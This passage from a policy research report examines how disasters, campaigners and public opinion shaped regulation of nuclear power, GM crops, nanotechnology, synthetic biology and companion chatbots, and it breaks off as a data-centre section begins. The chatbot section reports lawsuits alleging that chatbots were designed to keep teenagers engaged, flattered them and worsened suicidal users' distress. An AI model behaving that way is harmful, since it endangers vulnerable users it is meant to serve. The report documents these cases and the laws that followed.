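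That may be right about France, but in Italy opinion probably caused at least part of the policy. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum in November 1987, and the country then gave up its reactors. The French figures also have a simpler explanation. By 1988 reactors produced 70 per cent of France's electricity, and people may have supported them because closing them would have been extremely expensive.

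In *Evolution of Environmental Attitudes in the European Community*, Hofrichter and Reif (1990) found that Chernobyl had a clear and lasting effect on attitudes to nuclear energy in every country they studied. This is compatible with the protest data, because an accident can change opinion almost everywhere but lead to protests only where someone has organised them and they seem likely to achieve something.

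### What Chernobyl changed

Protest turnout is a poor guide to policy. At the time of the Chernobyl accident, the Dutch government was about to choose sites for two new nuclear plants and faced an election within weeks. It quickly postponed the decision and ordered new safety studies, and the few rallies drew only a few dozen people each. In October 1986 the Swiss government postponed the planned Kaiseraugst plant, which deprived the anti-nuclear movement of its best target. Four years later Swiss voters approved a ten-year moratorium on new plants. Ranking national reactions by turnout alone would put the Netherlands last, although Dutch opponents of nuclear power won a concession faster than German opponents did. The pattern resembles Wlezien's thermostat model, in which public demand falls once policy has moved, except that here the government acted before most of the demand appeared.

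West German protesters waited much longer. After Chernobyl, the Social Democratic government of North Rhine-Westphalia refused to license a new type of reactor at Kalkar. In the autumn the national party resolved to phase out nuclear power within ten years, but it was in opposition. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens passed a phase-out law in 2002, sixteen years after the accident, and the last German reactors closed in 2023.

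Chernobyl accounts for only part of this. The historian Karena Kalmbach argues in Clean Energy Wire's *Nuclear power wouldn't have stood a chance even without Chernobyl* that the German industry was in trouble before the accident. The same was true in much of western Europe. In 1973 the European Economic Community expected to have 160,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 1985. By 1979 it expected only 71,000, and *Resources* attributes much of the reduction to public opposition.

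Chernobyl clearly caused the food bans and the sudden postponements, since nobody had planned them before the reactor exploded. It also led to West Germany's first federal environment ministry, which Kalmbach traces to confusion among the German states after the accident. The Social Democrats had been moving toward a nuclear phase-out for at least two years, so Chernobyl probably just brought their decision forward. Europe's nuclear plans had begun to decline more than a decade before the accident.

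### Birkland on disasters and the groups that use them

The nuclear cases do not show whether organisation matters in the same way for other kinds of disaster. The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied this question in the United States. His *After Disaster* (1997) compared four kinds of focusing event: earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He tracked attention to them in the *New York Times* and in testimony to congressional committees. The testimony was especially useful because it recorded who came to Washington after a disaster and what they asked for.

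Earthquakes and hurricanes led to different discussions in Congress. Seismologists and engineers had campaigned for years for research and safer buildings, and an earthquake gave them another chance to make their case. Hurricanes had no comparable group of advocates, so witnesses talked mostly about relief for the places hit. More generally, Birkland wrote in a 1998 article that a focusing event can change which issues dominate a policy area and can bring groups into action, some trying to widen the issue and others trying to contain it. The size of the effect depends on the kind of event and on which groups are already active in that area.

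His best example of a disaster that produced a law is the *Exxon Valdez*, an oil tanker that hit a reef off Alaska on 24 March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress had been trying for fourteen years to agree on an oil spill law. One of the main disputes was over preemption. Some members wanted a single federal limit on what a polluter would have to pay, and others wanted to let states impose stricter rules. Environmental groups were well established and knew what they wanted, and photographs of dying birds and sea otters showed everyone else the harm. President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act on 18 August 1990, almost seventeen months after the spill. It raised shipowners' liability, required double hulls on new tankers and let the states keep their stricter laws.

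The spill ended a deadlock that might otherwise have gone on for years. There was already a campaign for a law, and much of what Congress passed had been under discussion since the 1970s. But people who had wanted the act in 1975 had nothing to show for their efforts until the spill fourteen years later.

Birkland contrasts the spill with Three Mile Island, which had less concrete results. He attributes this to the damage from the reactor being hard to see and to nuclear politics already being highly polarised, with strong groups on both sides that had made up their minds. The comparison can't show which reason mattered more, because the oil spill differed from the reactor accident in both respects. But the second reason shows why counting only the people who want regulation can mislead. After the accident, the anti-nuclear movement had members, lawyers and much public sympathy, but it faced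 an industry with billions of dollars invested in plants it wanted to keep running.

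## European opposition to GM crops and scientists' fear of public fear

Genetically modified (GM) crops are plants whose DNA scientists have altered directly, for example to survive a weedkiller or poison the insects that eat them. European governments stopped approving new ones in the late 1990s, although GM food had caused no accident like Three Mile Island, let alone Chernobyl. Scientists in newer fields took the episode as a warning about the public, and many of them spent years trying to avoid similar opposition.

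### Two decades of preparation

Schurman and Munro (2006), in *Ideas, thinkers, and social networks*, trace European opposition to GM food to the United States in the 1970s, although a common explanation is that food scares had made Europeans nervous. Two Californian scientists worked out how to splice genes in 1973, and within a year people in several American cities were debating the risks. In 1977 the activists Jeremy Rifkin and Ted Howard published a widely read attack on genetic engineering. For the next twenty years the critics had no mass following, no powerful allies, little money and no lasting victories. They read technical papers, sued regulators, wrote books and argued with one another.

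Many of them had already campaigned against the Vietnam War, nuclear power or pesticides. Terri Goldberg, who ran an early group of critical scientists, recalled that they wished someone had questioned the chemical and nuclear industries early enough to influence them. With genetics they could start early, and another member remembered discussing GM crops before anyone had any prospect of making them.

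The network reached Europe in the 1980s. Benedict Haerlin, a young German Green in the European Parliament, visited Washington in 1986 and met Rifkin. He later said, in an article on the website of IATP, an American farm policy institute, that he was struck that scientists were creating new kinds of creature while few people knew or cared. He went home, took up the issue and hired one of Rifkin's staff as an adviser. In 1987 about forty people from 22 countries met for four days in Bogève, France, and agreed on a joint position. When Greenpeace began an international campaign against GM crops in 1996, Haerlin coordinated its fifteen full-time campaigners.

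Safety was only one of the campaigners' concerns. In 1980 the US Supreme Court allowed patents on genetically engineered microbes, and a 1985 ruling extended them to plants. Critics expected that a few companies would end up owning the world's seeds and that farmers would lose the right to replant what they had grown. Campaigners who had worked on hunger thought it came from poverty and unequal power, which better seeds would not fix. Many were angriest that companies were making a choice for everyone without asking them. Detailed claims about health and the environment became prominent only in the 1990s, when environmental scientists joined the campaign.

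In *Activism and the new agricultural biotechnologies* (2010), an introduction to their book *Fighting for the Future of Food*, Schurman and Munro describe activists and companies as living in separate "lifeworlds", each with its own common sense. They reject the idea that the campaigners were simply against science. Company scientists were excited about what they had made, managers came to share their excitement, and the firms oversold their products, which helped their opponents. The book does not take a side on who was right.

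### Soya, supermarkets and the halt to approvals

In March 1996 the British government announced that people might be catching BSE, or mad cow disease, from cattle. Two weeks later the European Commission approved imports of soya that the American company Monsanto had genetically modified to survive its weedkiller, Roundup. The first shipments arrived in November, unlabelled and mixed with ordinary soya. Greenpeace blockaded ports and asked why consumers had no choice about eating the modified soya.

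British shoppers took more than two years to respond to GM food in large numbers. *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (Marris, Wynne and colleagues, 2001) reports that a clearly labelled paste made from GM tomatoes was selling well in two supermarkets in 1996. In August 1998 a scientist, Arpad Pusztai, said on television that animal tests of a GM vegetable had shown possible harm. In February 1999 Greenpeace organised an event where other scientists protested at how Pusztai had been treated, and the press covered GM food for months. A new coalition that wanted a five-year freeze included both radical environmentalists and the very traditional Townswomen's Guild. By July 1999, after many calls from customers, three big supermarkets had removed GM ingredients first from their own brands and then from everything they sold. Most large food retailers in Britain followed.

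Supermarkets were probably easier to pressure than governments. A chain could buy its soya elsewhere at a modest cost, and customers who disliked its position on GM food could shop at a competitor. Schurman (2004), in *Fighting "frankenfoods"*, considers the structure of the industry a main reason for the European movement's success. A comparison with the United States in *Targeting capital* (Schurman and Munro, 2009) supports this. It finds that the British campaign effectively closed the market for GM food, while a similar American campaign had a negligible effect even though its network was older, so good organisation clearly wasn't enough.

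European governments meanwhile disagreed over whether to allow GM crops. In December 1996 the Commission announced that it would approve an insect-resistant maize, although only France had been willing to vote for it. Austria and Luxembourg banned the maize, and Italy did so briefly. France at first refused to let its own farmers grow it, then allowed it after an election, but its highest administrative court suspended the permission when Greenpeace and another group appealed. On 25 June 1999 France and four other states declared that they would block new approvals. There had been none since April 1998, and there were no more until 2004, after the EU adopted stricter rules.

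The campaigners did well on some of their aims and badly on others.

| What campaigners wanted | What they got | When |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on GM food | Labels on some products, later extended to food made from GM crops even if no altered DNA remained in it | 1997 and 2003 |
| No new GM crops | A suspension that no statute required | April 1998 to early 2004 |
| No patents on living things | An EU law protecting patents on biotechnological inventions | July 1998 |
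| A public decision about whether to use the technology | Consultations, such as a French citizens' conference | From 1998 |

The patent law passed while the campaign was growing fast, so a forecaster who knew only that public anger was rising would have been wrong about the law's direction. The suspension came two years and seven months after the first soya shipments, and the full labelling rules came almost seven years after them.

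Opposition to GM crops hurt companies before the rules were finished. The Nation's *The Politics of Food* reports that American soya exports to Europe fell from $2.1 billion in 1996 to $1.1 billion in 1999, though falling soya prices must explain some of the drop. Deutsche Bank told investors to get out of agricultural biotechnology. In October 1999 Monsanto's chief executive, Robert Shapiro, apologised to Greenpeace for enthusiasm that people could have taken for arrogance.

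### Regulation without a disaster

In 2006, Schurman and Munro wrote that GM crops had still caused no environmental disaster and that nobody was known to have died from eating them. Regulation therefore does not always wait for a disaster. However, BSE may have served as a substitute, since it was a deadly failure of food regulation that came just before GM soya. Issues in Science and Technology's *More than a Food Fight* describes how the British government misled people about BSE and left many sceptical of any science connected with government or industry. The French newspaper *Libération* linked BSE to GM soya on its front page in November 1996 with a warning about "mad soya".

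The dates fit this account poorly. West Germany argued most fiercely about genetic engineering between 1985 and 1991, after the Greens entered parliament, and passed a gene law in 1990, six years before the BSE announcement. In Britain, where BSE did the most damage, shoppers kept buying GM tomato paste after the announcement. BSE may well have strengthened the later British reaction, but it can't explain when either country's dispute began.

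Marris and colleagues also had direct evidence of how people thought about BSE, from 55 focus group sessions held in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain in 1998 and 1999. Participants often brought up BSE, but as one of many examples of how institutions normally behave, not as something that had destroyed their trust. Since all the sessions took place after the BSE announcement, participants may have remembered their earlier trust as weaker than it was.

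More surprisingly, the views people expressed in the sessions were very similar in all five countries, and hardly changed over a year in which the British and French controversies grew sharply. So differences in what ordinary people thought about GM food can't account for the differences in how hard countries fought over it. Koopmans and Duyvendak had found something comparable after Chernobyl, when the same radioactive cloud led to mass protest in some countries and little in others. In France, Marris and colleagues attributed the early uproar over GM food mainly to the government's own reversals, which alarmed people and gave campaigners an opportunity.

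Europe has rarely gone long without a scandal about food, science or government. Counting any recent one as the missing disaster would save the substitute theory, but the theory would then fit almost any law, so it couldn't be used to predict one.

### Nanophobia-phobia

By 2003 the GM dispute had become a lesson for scientists in nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre. Physics World's *Nano threats and challenges* (2003) reported growing worry about a backlash, prompted by *Prey*, Michael Crichton's thriller about swarms of tiny robots. The worst fear was that the public would reject nanotechnology as Britain and other countries had rejected GM food.

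Arie Rip, a philosopher of science and technology at the University of Twente, studied this worry in *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists* (2006). He used "folk theory" to mean a general belief that people draw from some experience and use to decide what to do next, without checking it systematically. One such belief was that the public greets a new technology with "wow" and later turns to "yuck". The researcher Vicki Colvin had told the US Congress in 2003 that GM crops had followed this path and that nanotechnologists should learn from them. Rip disagreed, because there had been critics since the 1970s. British shoppers do seem to have changed their minds about the tomato paste, but their buying a cheap tin of it is little evidence of initial enthusiasm.

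Rip called another of these beliefs *nanophobia-phobia*, "the phobia that there is a public phobia". Scientists believed that the public feared nanotechnology, but they had little evidence for this. The blog post *Nanophobia-phobia* (2006) gives some of his reasons. People who read the novel *Prey* tended to finish it more interested in nanotechnology and more positive about it. In 1982 Rip had found that chemists liked chemistry more than the public did, but that the public disliked it much less than chemists supposed. Neither finding proves much by itself. Few people had read *Prey*, and those who choose to read about nanorobots may like technology anyway. But the scientists had even less evidence for a public phobia. According to Soft Machines' *Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists*, insiders widely feared that a film of *Prey* would set off a major backlash.

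### What the fear led funders to do

Claire Marris, who had worked on the GM focus groups, found the same pattern in synthetic biology, which tries to make designing organisms more like engineering. She spent five years among the field's scientists and funders and sat on some of their committees. In *The Construction of Imaginaries of the Public as a Threat to Synthetic Biology* (2015), she called their fear of the public's fear *synbiophobia-phobia*. In 2009, for example, a British research council had listed public fears as the field's main threat and expected them to obstruct research as they had with GM.

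This fear led funders to pay for ethics reports, opinion polls, public dialogues and posts for social scientists. Marris credited the field with doing this earlier than others had, but thought most of it rested on the *deficit model*, the belief that people oppose a technology because they don't understand the science. American pollsters asked people about synthetic biology before and after giving them a short description of it, and expected the description to reassure them. Fewer people had no opinion afterwards, but overall views became slightly more negative. In the 2013 poll, 61 per cent still wanted the research to go ahead, while 34 per cent wanted a ban until the risks were better understood.

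A British dialogue in 2010 brought 129 people together several times for a total of 14 hours. Participants wanted to know what the research was for, why scientists wanted to do it, what they would gain, what else it might do, and how they could be sure they were right. Marris read these as questions about who sets the direction of research and who answers for it. Funders mostly heard conditional support and a request for stronger safety rules and well-intentioned scientists. They responded by pressing scientists to advertise the benefits to society, which was close to the overselling that had hurt Monsanto.

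In 2012 Marris and the sociologist Jane Calvert helped to write a national plan for synthetic biology. The organisers first asked them for a chapter called "Acceptability", but they persuaded the group to make it about responsible innovation. The final layout still had a large heading, "Public acceptability", above text they had written to challenge that idea. Marris later described how the plan helped to win government money. In January 2015, Shapira and Gök reported in *UK Synthetic Biology Centres tasked with addressing public concerns* that £40 million of new funding came with support for responsible innovation, including analysing social media to spot public concerns early.

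Marris was a participant with a grievance, and she chose which conversations to report, but much of her evidence can be checked in published documents. Campaign groups were sometimes invited to debates, but the council that led the field in Britain had no lay members and no critics from social movements. Scientists looked for groups that would be easier to talk to, such as patients' organisations or Oxfam, which they expected to welcome a cheaper malaria drug. But Oxfam had already argued that cheap malaria drugs without proper diagnosis would do little for health.

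### Publics as a threat

Welsh and Wynne (2013), in *Science, scientism and imaginaries of publics in the UK*, place such attitudes in a longer history. They argue that from about 1950 British scientific institutions imagined the public as passive and hardly worth considering. In the 1990s the institutions began to see it as a potential threat because it did not understand science. Since about 2000 they have also seen politically active publics as a threat for the state to control. Because the older attitudes continued alongside the newer ones, almost any official statement fits one of the three, which makes the scheme hard to test. The paper is most useful for raising the puzzle of why governments invited people to discuss science while increasing the surveillance and policing of people who protested about it.

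In *Dis-inviting the Unruly Public* (2015), Stevienna de Saille described how organisers can exclude people even while inviting the public to take part. They may screen out anyone with a prior opinion as biased, or vet the questions to remove awkward ones. The people who remain had no view until they were given information. De Saille also doubted that distrust of science was the problem. In a 2013 European survey, 82 per cent thought scientists paid at least some attention to the effects of their work, while only 4 per cent considered politicians qualified to explain those effects.

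This research is the closest scholarly precedent for criticising how AI strategy writing treats the public, but only part of it applies to AI. Rip complained that scientists had invented a hostile public, whereas polls in 2026 found more Americans negative about AI than positive. Many AI writers also hope for a backlash, while nanotechnologists dreaded one. Marris complained that when people asked what a technology was for and who would control it, experts recorded only how afraid they were. That criticism fits AI much better. Brookings did something similar when it predicted an AI backlash from the level of public concern without asking what the worried people wanted.

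### Were the campaigners right?

Many scientists drew a simpler lesson from GM crops, that exaggerated fears had led to excessive regulation and blocked innovation. Volker ter Meulen, who chaired a synthetic biology group for the world's science academies, made this argument in 2014. Marris quotes him as an example of the attitude she criticises, but she doesn't show that he is wrong. He has the stronger case on food safety, since years of eating approved GM crops have not produced the illnesses that some campaigners warned of. But it would be hasty to call the opposition a moral panic, as some people now call concern about chatbots, because a person could accept that GM soya was safe to eat and still object to the patent on it.

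The campaigners did not speak for everyone either. People in the focus groups did not demand "zero risk", as some campaigners did. They took it for granted that nobody could foresee every effect of a new technology, and wanted officials to admit this. Most had mixed feelings about GM crops and could see possible benefits. Marris and colleagues argue that experts misunderstood the public partly because they encountered it mainly through activists, who take firmer positions than most people do. Someone who stops imagining a frightened public can repeat this mistake by treating organised campaigners as the public.

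The harm also spread well beyond Europe. Messer, in a review of *Fighting for the Future of Food*, notes that Monsanto gave up GM potatoes and wheat because food companies, and eventually farmers, feared losing customers. Resistance in Europe encouraged resistance among its trading partners, including those in Africa. Messer had interviewed biotechnology researchers for a decade and thought the book gave too little weight to their motives, since many sincerely hoped to end hunger. It is uncertain whether GM crops would have done much to reduce hunger. But African farmers who might have gained from them were also a public by Dewey's definition, because a dispute between other people seriously affected them, and they had far less say in it than Greenpeace or the Townswomen's Guild.

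## Bereaved parents and the laws on companion chatbots

American laws on companion chatbots followed the deaths of teenagers, whereas European campaigners won rules on GM crops without any known deaths from eating them. A companion chatbot is an AI system that can sustain a human-like relationship with someone over many conversations. Character.AI markets its chatbots as companions, and some people use general systems such as ChatGPT in the same way. By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots, all less than two years after the first American lawsuit over a teenager's death involving one.

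### Two families go to court

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of talking to ChatGPT, and his parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI that August. Each suit alleges that the company designed its product to keep young people talking, and that the chatbot made a suicidal boy's situation worse instead of getting him help. OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death.

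The families could read what the chatbots had written, which investigators of an AI-assisted pandemic probably could not do. Nobody can tell from the records what either boy would have done without a chatbot, but they made it hard to argue that AI had played no part.

The parents were new to the subject, but the Social Media Victims Law Center, which helped to bring Garcia's case, had already sued social media companies for other families. The Tech Justice Law Project worked on both chatbot suits. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims against Character.AI and Google go ahead. In January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle with her and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury will decide what caused Sewell's death.

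Garcia and Matthew Raine testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 September 2025, along with a mother whose son had harmed himself. According to IAPP's *Age content restrictions could be coming next for AI chatbots*, the parents and two expert witnesses all said that chatbots needed some form of safety testing, and perhaps age checks. One of the experts came from Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews films, apps and other media for families. Torney (2025), in *Written Testimony*, said it served more than 150 million parents and educators. Few AI campaigns have an audience close to that size, although these people are not necessarily members. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025) also includes a statement from the Digital Childhood Alliance and a survey by the conservative Institute for Family Studies, so the parents had potential allies in both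 parties. Raine (2025), in *Written Testimony*, told the senators that his family had started a foundation in Adam's name.

### SB 243

State senator Steve Padilla introduced California's SB 243 on 30 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending the California Business and Professions Code*. He introduced it eleven months after Sewell's death, three months after Sewell's mother filed her lawsuit, and before Adam Raine died.

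California had been legislating on similar worries for years before SB 243. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025) lists a 2022 law on the design of online services for children and a 2024 law on "addictive" social media feeds, both of which companies were fighting in court. SB 243 extended the concern about addiction to chatbots. In its April 2025 form, the bill would have stopped chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to spend more time chatting. It would also have required a plan for responding to suicidal users, reminders that the chatbot was not human, and regular outside audits, and it would have allowed injured users to sue.

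Paediatricians, psychiatrists and Common Sense Media supported the bill. Business groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which defends free speech and privacy online, opposed it. EFF argued that the rule on rewards restricted speech, including speech to adults, without good evidence that chatbot addiction was serious enough to justify the restriction.

Garcia travelled from Florida several times to testify for the bill. Transparency Coalition's *Heartbreaking testimony in California Assembly for AI companion chatbot bill SB 243* (2025) reports that she told a committee in July that the chatbot had never referred Sewell to a crisis line. With a law like this in place, she said, "he might still be alive today". She wanted AI to be safe for its users, and said she did not want to stifle innovation.

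The Raines' lawsuit brought a second wave of attention at the end of August, and Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature about Adam. Nine days after the suit, legislators weakened the bill. The California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025) records that the amendments of 4 September replaced outside audits with self-reporting, exempted smart speakers and video games, and limited the three-hourly reminders to users the company knew were minors. The bill also no longer limited rewards. The Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, withdrew its support and said the bill now did little more than signal good values.

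The weaker version passed by 59 votes to 1 in the Assembly and 33 to 3 in the Senate. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, just under a year after Garcia sued. In *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, Garcia welcomed the law for finally requiring companies to protect suicidal users. This was her main demand and the one most closely connected to Sewell's death. The law also kept the right to sue. Most of the dropped provisions had come from other people's concerns about compulsive use and weak oversight.

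### The vetoed bill and Adam's Law

Newsom vetoed AB 1064 the same day. This stricter bill, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and sponsored by Common Sense Media, would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms. These included encouraging self-harm, engaging in sexual exchanges, and putting agreement with a child ahead of facts or safety.

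Industry groups replied that no general chatbot could meet this standard, so companies would have to exclude minors. They had a point, since developers can make a model flatter people less but can't yet guarantee that it never flatters them. Newsom gave a similar reason for his veto. In his message, included in the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), he cites SB 243, the weaker bill he had signed, as action already taken and promises another bill the next year. In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), Common Sense Media blamed a multimillion-dollar lobbying campaign for the veto.

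Common Sense Media then proposed a California ballot measure with similar rules for November 2026. In December 2025 OpenAI proposed a rival measure modelled on SB 243. Padilla objected that OpenAI's measure would write weak protections into the state constitution and make them very hard to strengthen. On 9 January 2026 the two organisations announced a joint measure. CalMatters (2026) reported that the joint measure dropped two of Common Sense Media's demands, bans on student smartphones in schools and on minors using chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk. KQED reported complaints from other child-safety advocates that Common Sense Media had negotiated alone and left out the groups it had worked with on AB 1064.

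Reaction functions leave out the bargaining that can be part of public action. Common Sense Media could threaten OpenAI with an expensive campaign in front of voters, and OpenAI bargained with it. But a group strong enough to bargain can also give up things its allies wanted.

The legislature acted before the November vote. Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks worked together on SB 1119, which they named Adam's Law. Maria Raine campaigned for it and testified in April (Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, *Nation’s Strongest Chatbot Protections for Children Advance in California Legislature*, 2026). It passed the two chambers by 39 votes to 0 and 64 to 4, and Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, about seventeen months after Adam's death. Even OpenAI supported it (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026).

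| Provision | SB 243 in April 2025 | SB 243 as signed | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for responding to suicidal users | Yes | Yes | Yes, and in an emergency the company must alert a parent or connect the child to a crisis line |
| Reminders that the chatbot isn't human | Everyone | Known minors get them every three hours | Replaced by broader protections for children |
| Limits on features that encourage heavy use | Yes | No | Yes, for children |
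| Independent audits | Yes | No | Yes |
| Right of injured users to sue | Yes | Yes | Yes, for some violations |

Adam's Law restored much of what legislators had removed a year earlier. It also closed a loophole, criticized by the Tech Oversight Project, that let companies avoid their duties to minors by not knowing users' ages. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, explain that a company must now either determine each user's age or treat everyone as a child. The law makes companies liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against harmful responses, whereas AB 1064 set a standard that was nearly impossible to meet. Most of the law's duties begin in July 2027, more than two years after Adam's death.

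### Other states, the courts and Congress

Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, count laws in New York, California and Hawaii that were in force by September, and nine more that take effect in 2027. The nine include laws in Georgia, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, and in Democratic states such as Oregon and Washington. Far more bills failed or stalled. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 in 37 states. On 28 October New York added a second law, which bans a dozen "unsafe" features in chatbots that talk to children, including flattery and claims to have feelings. The state attorney general can sue companies that break the new law, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

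Companies helped write some of these laws. McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology firms were seeking wording that would exempt some of their main products. The number of states with chatbot laws therefore overstates how often the parents got what they wanted.

State attorneys general also used existing laws. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October, accusing it under consumer protection law of harming children and misleading adults. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that seven of the eight attorneys general were Republicans, and that 42 attorneys general had joined a similar action against Meta in 2023. Levy (2026) reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Meta had recently agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's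 safety. That settlement must have made this approach more attractive. The Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into seven chatbot companies in September 2025.

Some companies changed their products before any new law required it. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued, and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. Just over two weeks after Newsom vetoed AB 1064, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended conversations for users under 18. Newsom had feared that the bill would shut minors out of chatbots, and Character.AI, one of the companies most affected, then did much of this voluntarily. Lawsuits probably influenced this decision more than SB 243, which required much less.

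Congress was slower. Senators from both parties introduced bills, including one in October 2025 to ban AI companions for minors, which parents from the hearing supported. The House passed a package of online child-safety measures on 29 June 2026. A Senate committee later advanced four proposals, some covering chatbots, and Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that several senators considered the House package "toothless". The two chambers had not agreed on a law by the end of October 2026. Some opposition also came from outside the industry, including from EFF, which opposed one of the Senate bills in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026).

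### The campaign against a federal freeze

Child-safety groups had their biggest success in Washington when they helped defeat a proposed freeze on state AI laws. This happened before most people had heard of Adam Raine, and no new AI incident prompted it. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version used federal broadband money to pressure states into accepting a similar freeze. If the freeze had become law, SB 243 might have been unenforceable from its first day.

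The opponents had little in common, but they all had reasons to want state laws. Common Sense Media and other child-safety groups wanted to protect rules on chatbots and social media. Forty attorneys general from both parties wanted to keep their powers to protect consumers, and seventeen Republican governors objected to losing authority to Washington. Musicians and record companies wanted to save laws such as Tennessee's, which protects performers from AI copies of their voices. Labour unions wanted states to be able to regulate AI at work. AI safety groups such as Encode hoped that states would regulate frontier AI, while populist conservatives such as Steve Bannon did not trust large technology companies with a ten-year exemption.

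The coalition nearly split when Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, agreed with Ted Cruz, the freeze's main supporter, on a five-year version. It had exceptions for child safety and musicians' rights, both of which Blackburn had worked on. Critics said the exceptions were too weak, because the freeze could still block a state law that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later and proposed removing the freeze altogether. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

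The margin exaggerates how unpopular the freeze was among senators, since even Cruz voted to remove it once it had clearly lost. But the result is hard to explain if a political reaction needs an accident to start it. A threat to existing and future laws was enough, because the groups already had staff, allies and a clear idea of what they would lose. Past deaths still mattered, because Garcia's lawsuit had made the danger to children easier to explain.

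### Is this a moral panic?

The main alternative reading is that adults have panicked about young people and a new technology, as they often do. The psychologist Amy Orben described this pattern in a 2020 paper, *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*. It opens with a paediatrician who concluded in 1941 that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. Comic books, television and video games later caused similar alarm.

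Orben divides the cycle into four stages. A new technology spreads and people worry about what it does to the young. Politicians take up the worry and ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch, because research on the last technology left them little theory to build on. Their results come too slowly to guide policy, and by then attention has moved to another new technology.

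Ambrose (2026) argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that lawmakers reflexively try to protect children from every new technology, and that many chatbot bills copy ineffective ideas from social media regulation, such as age verification and blanket bans. Ambrose, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, accepts that some harms are documented and supports parental controls and targeted safeguards.

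The evidence on harm to young people in general is thin. Common Sense Media found that nearly three-quarters of American teenagers had tried AI companions by May 2025. About a third of users reported a negative experience, such as feeling uncomfortable with something a chatbot did. In a survey of 1,000 ChatGPT users, the few who used it as a companion were lonelier and socialised less. Lonely people have more reason to want a companion, so this doesn't show that the chatbot made them lonely.

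Deaths are even harder to interpret. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that is 1.2 million people a week. Some of them would die by suicide even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, so a list of deaths can't by itself show that chatbots raise the suicide rate.

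But the parents' main demand doesn't depend on the suicide rate. If more than a million people a week tell a product that they may be in danger, how it responds matters a great deal, whether or not the product is good for the average user. The companies changed their products, so they evidently agreed that they could do better. Orben's argument is mostly about bad timing in research and policy. She did not claim that new technologies are harmless, and she wanted researchers to produce useful evidence sooner.

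Her criticism is stronger against other parts of the new laws. Limits on a chatbot's memory, flattery and hours of use are based on the theory that companions make children dependent, which researchers have barely begun to test. These limits may be useless, or may keep some isolated teenagers from something that helped them.

### Why child safety moved faster than catastrophic risk

California enacted a statute on frontier AI two weeks before SB 243, its child safety law on companion chatbots. But laws on companion chatbots spread much further, to twelve states in under two years, and passed with large majorities from both parties.

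Part of the reason is that the harm had already happened to identifiable people, and their parents could sue. Nobody can sue over a catastrophe that may happen in 2030, because a lawsuit needs an injured plaintiff. The parents could also tell legislators what had happened without asking them to accept a forecast. Message tests such as *From Catastrophic to Concrete* have found that people respond better to concerns about children than to warnings of extinction, and a bereaved parent can express those concerns more persuasively than a test message can.

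The campaign also got much of what it needed from lawyers, legislators and child-safety groups who had spent years working on the harms of social media and knew which arguments courts and opponents would raise. Their demands were easy to split into steps that were each useful without the next. California could require a suicide protocol in 2025 and audits in 2026. People who want to halt frontier AI until it is safe have fewer useful partial measures to propose.

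Finally, the industry could accept these laws without much harm to its business. OpenAI could endorse Adam's Law and keep building larger models, whereas strict limits on frontier AI would restrict its main business. President Trump's December 2025 order, which sought to override state AI laws, asked for federal legislation that would exempt child-safety protections. Such an exemption might satisfy many of the parents' allies, and AI safety groups would then have to oppose the next proposed freeze on state AI laws with a much smaller coalition.

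## Local opposition to data centres

In 2025 and 2026, residents in nearly every American state organised against data centres, the warehouses of computers on which companies train and run AI. Most objected to the size of the buildings and the amount of electricity they needed. No AI accident had prompted the opposition, whereas the parents who campaigned for chatbot laws were angry about what an AI product had told their children. By the end of 2026, residents had stopped dozens of projects, and several states had elected governors who promised to pause construction.

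### What residents object to

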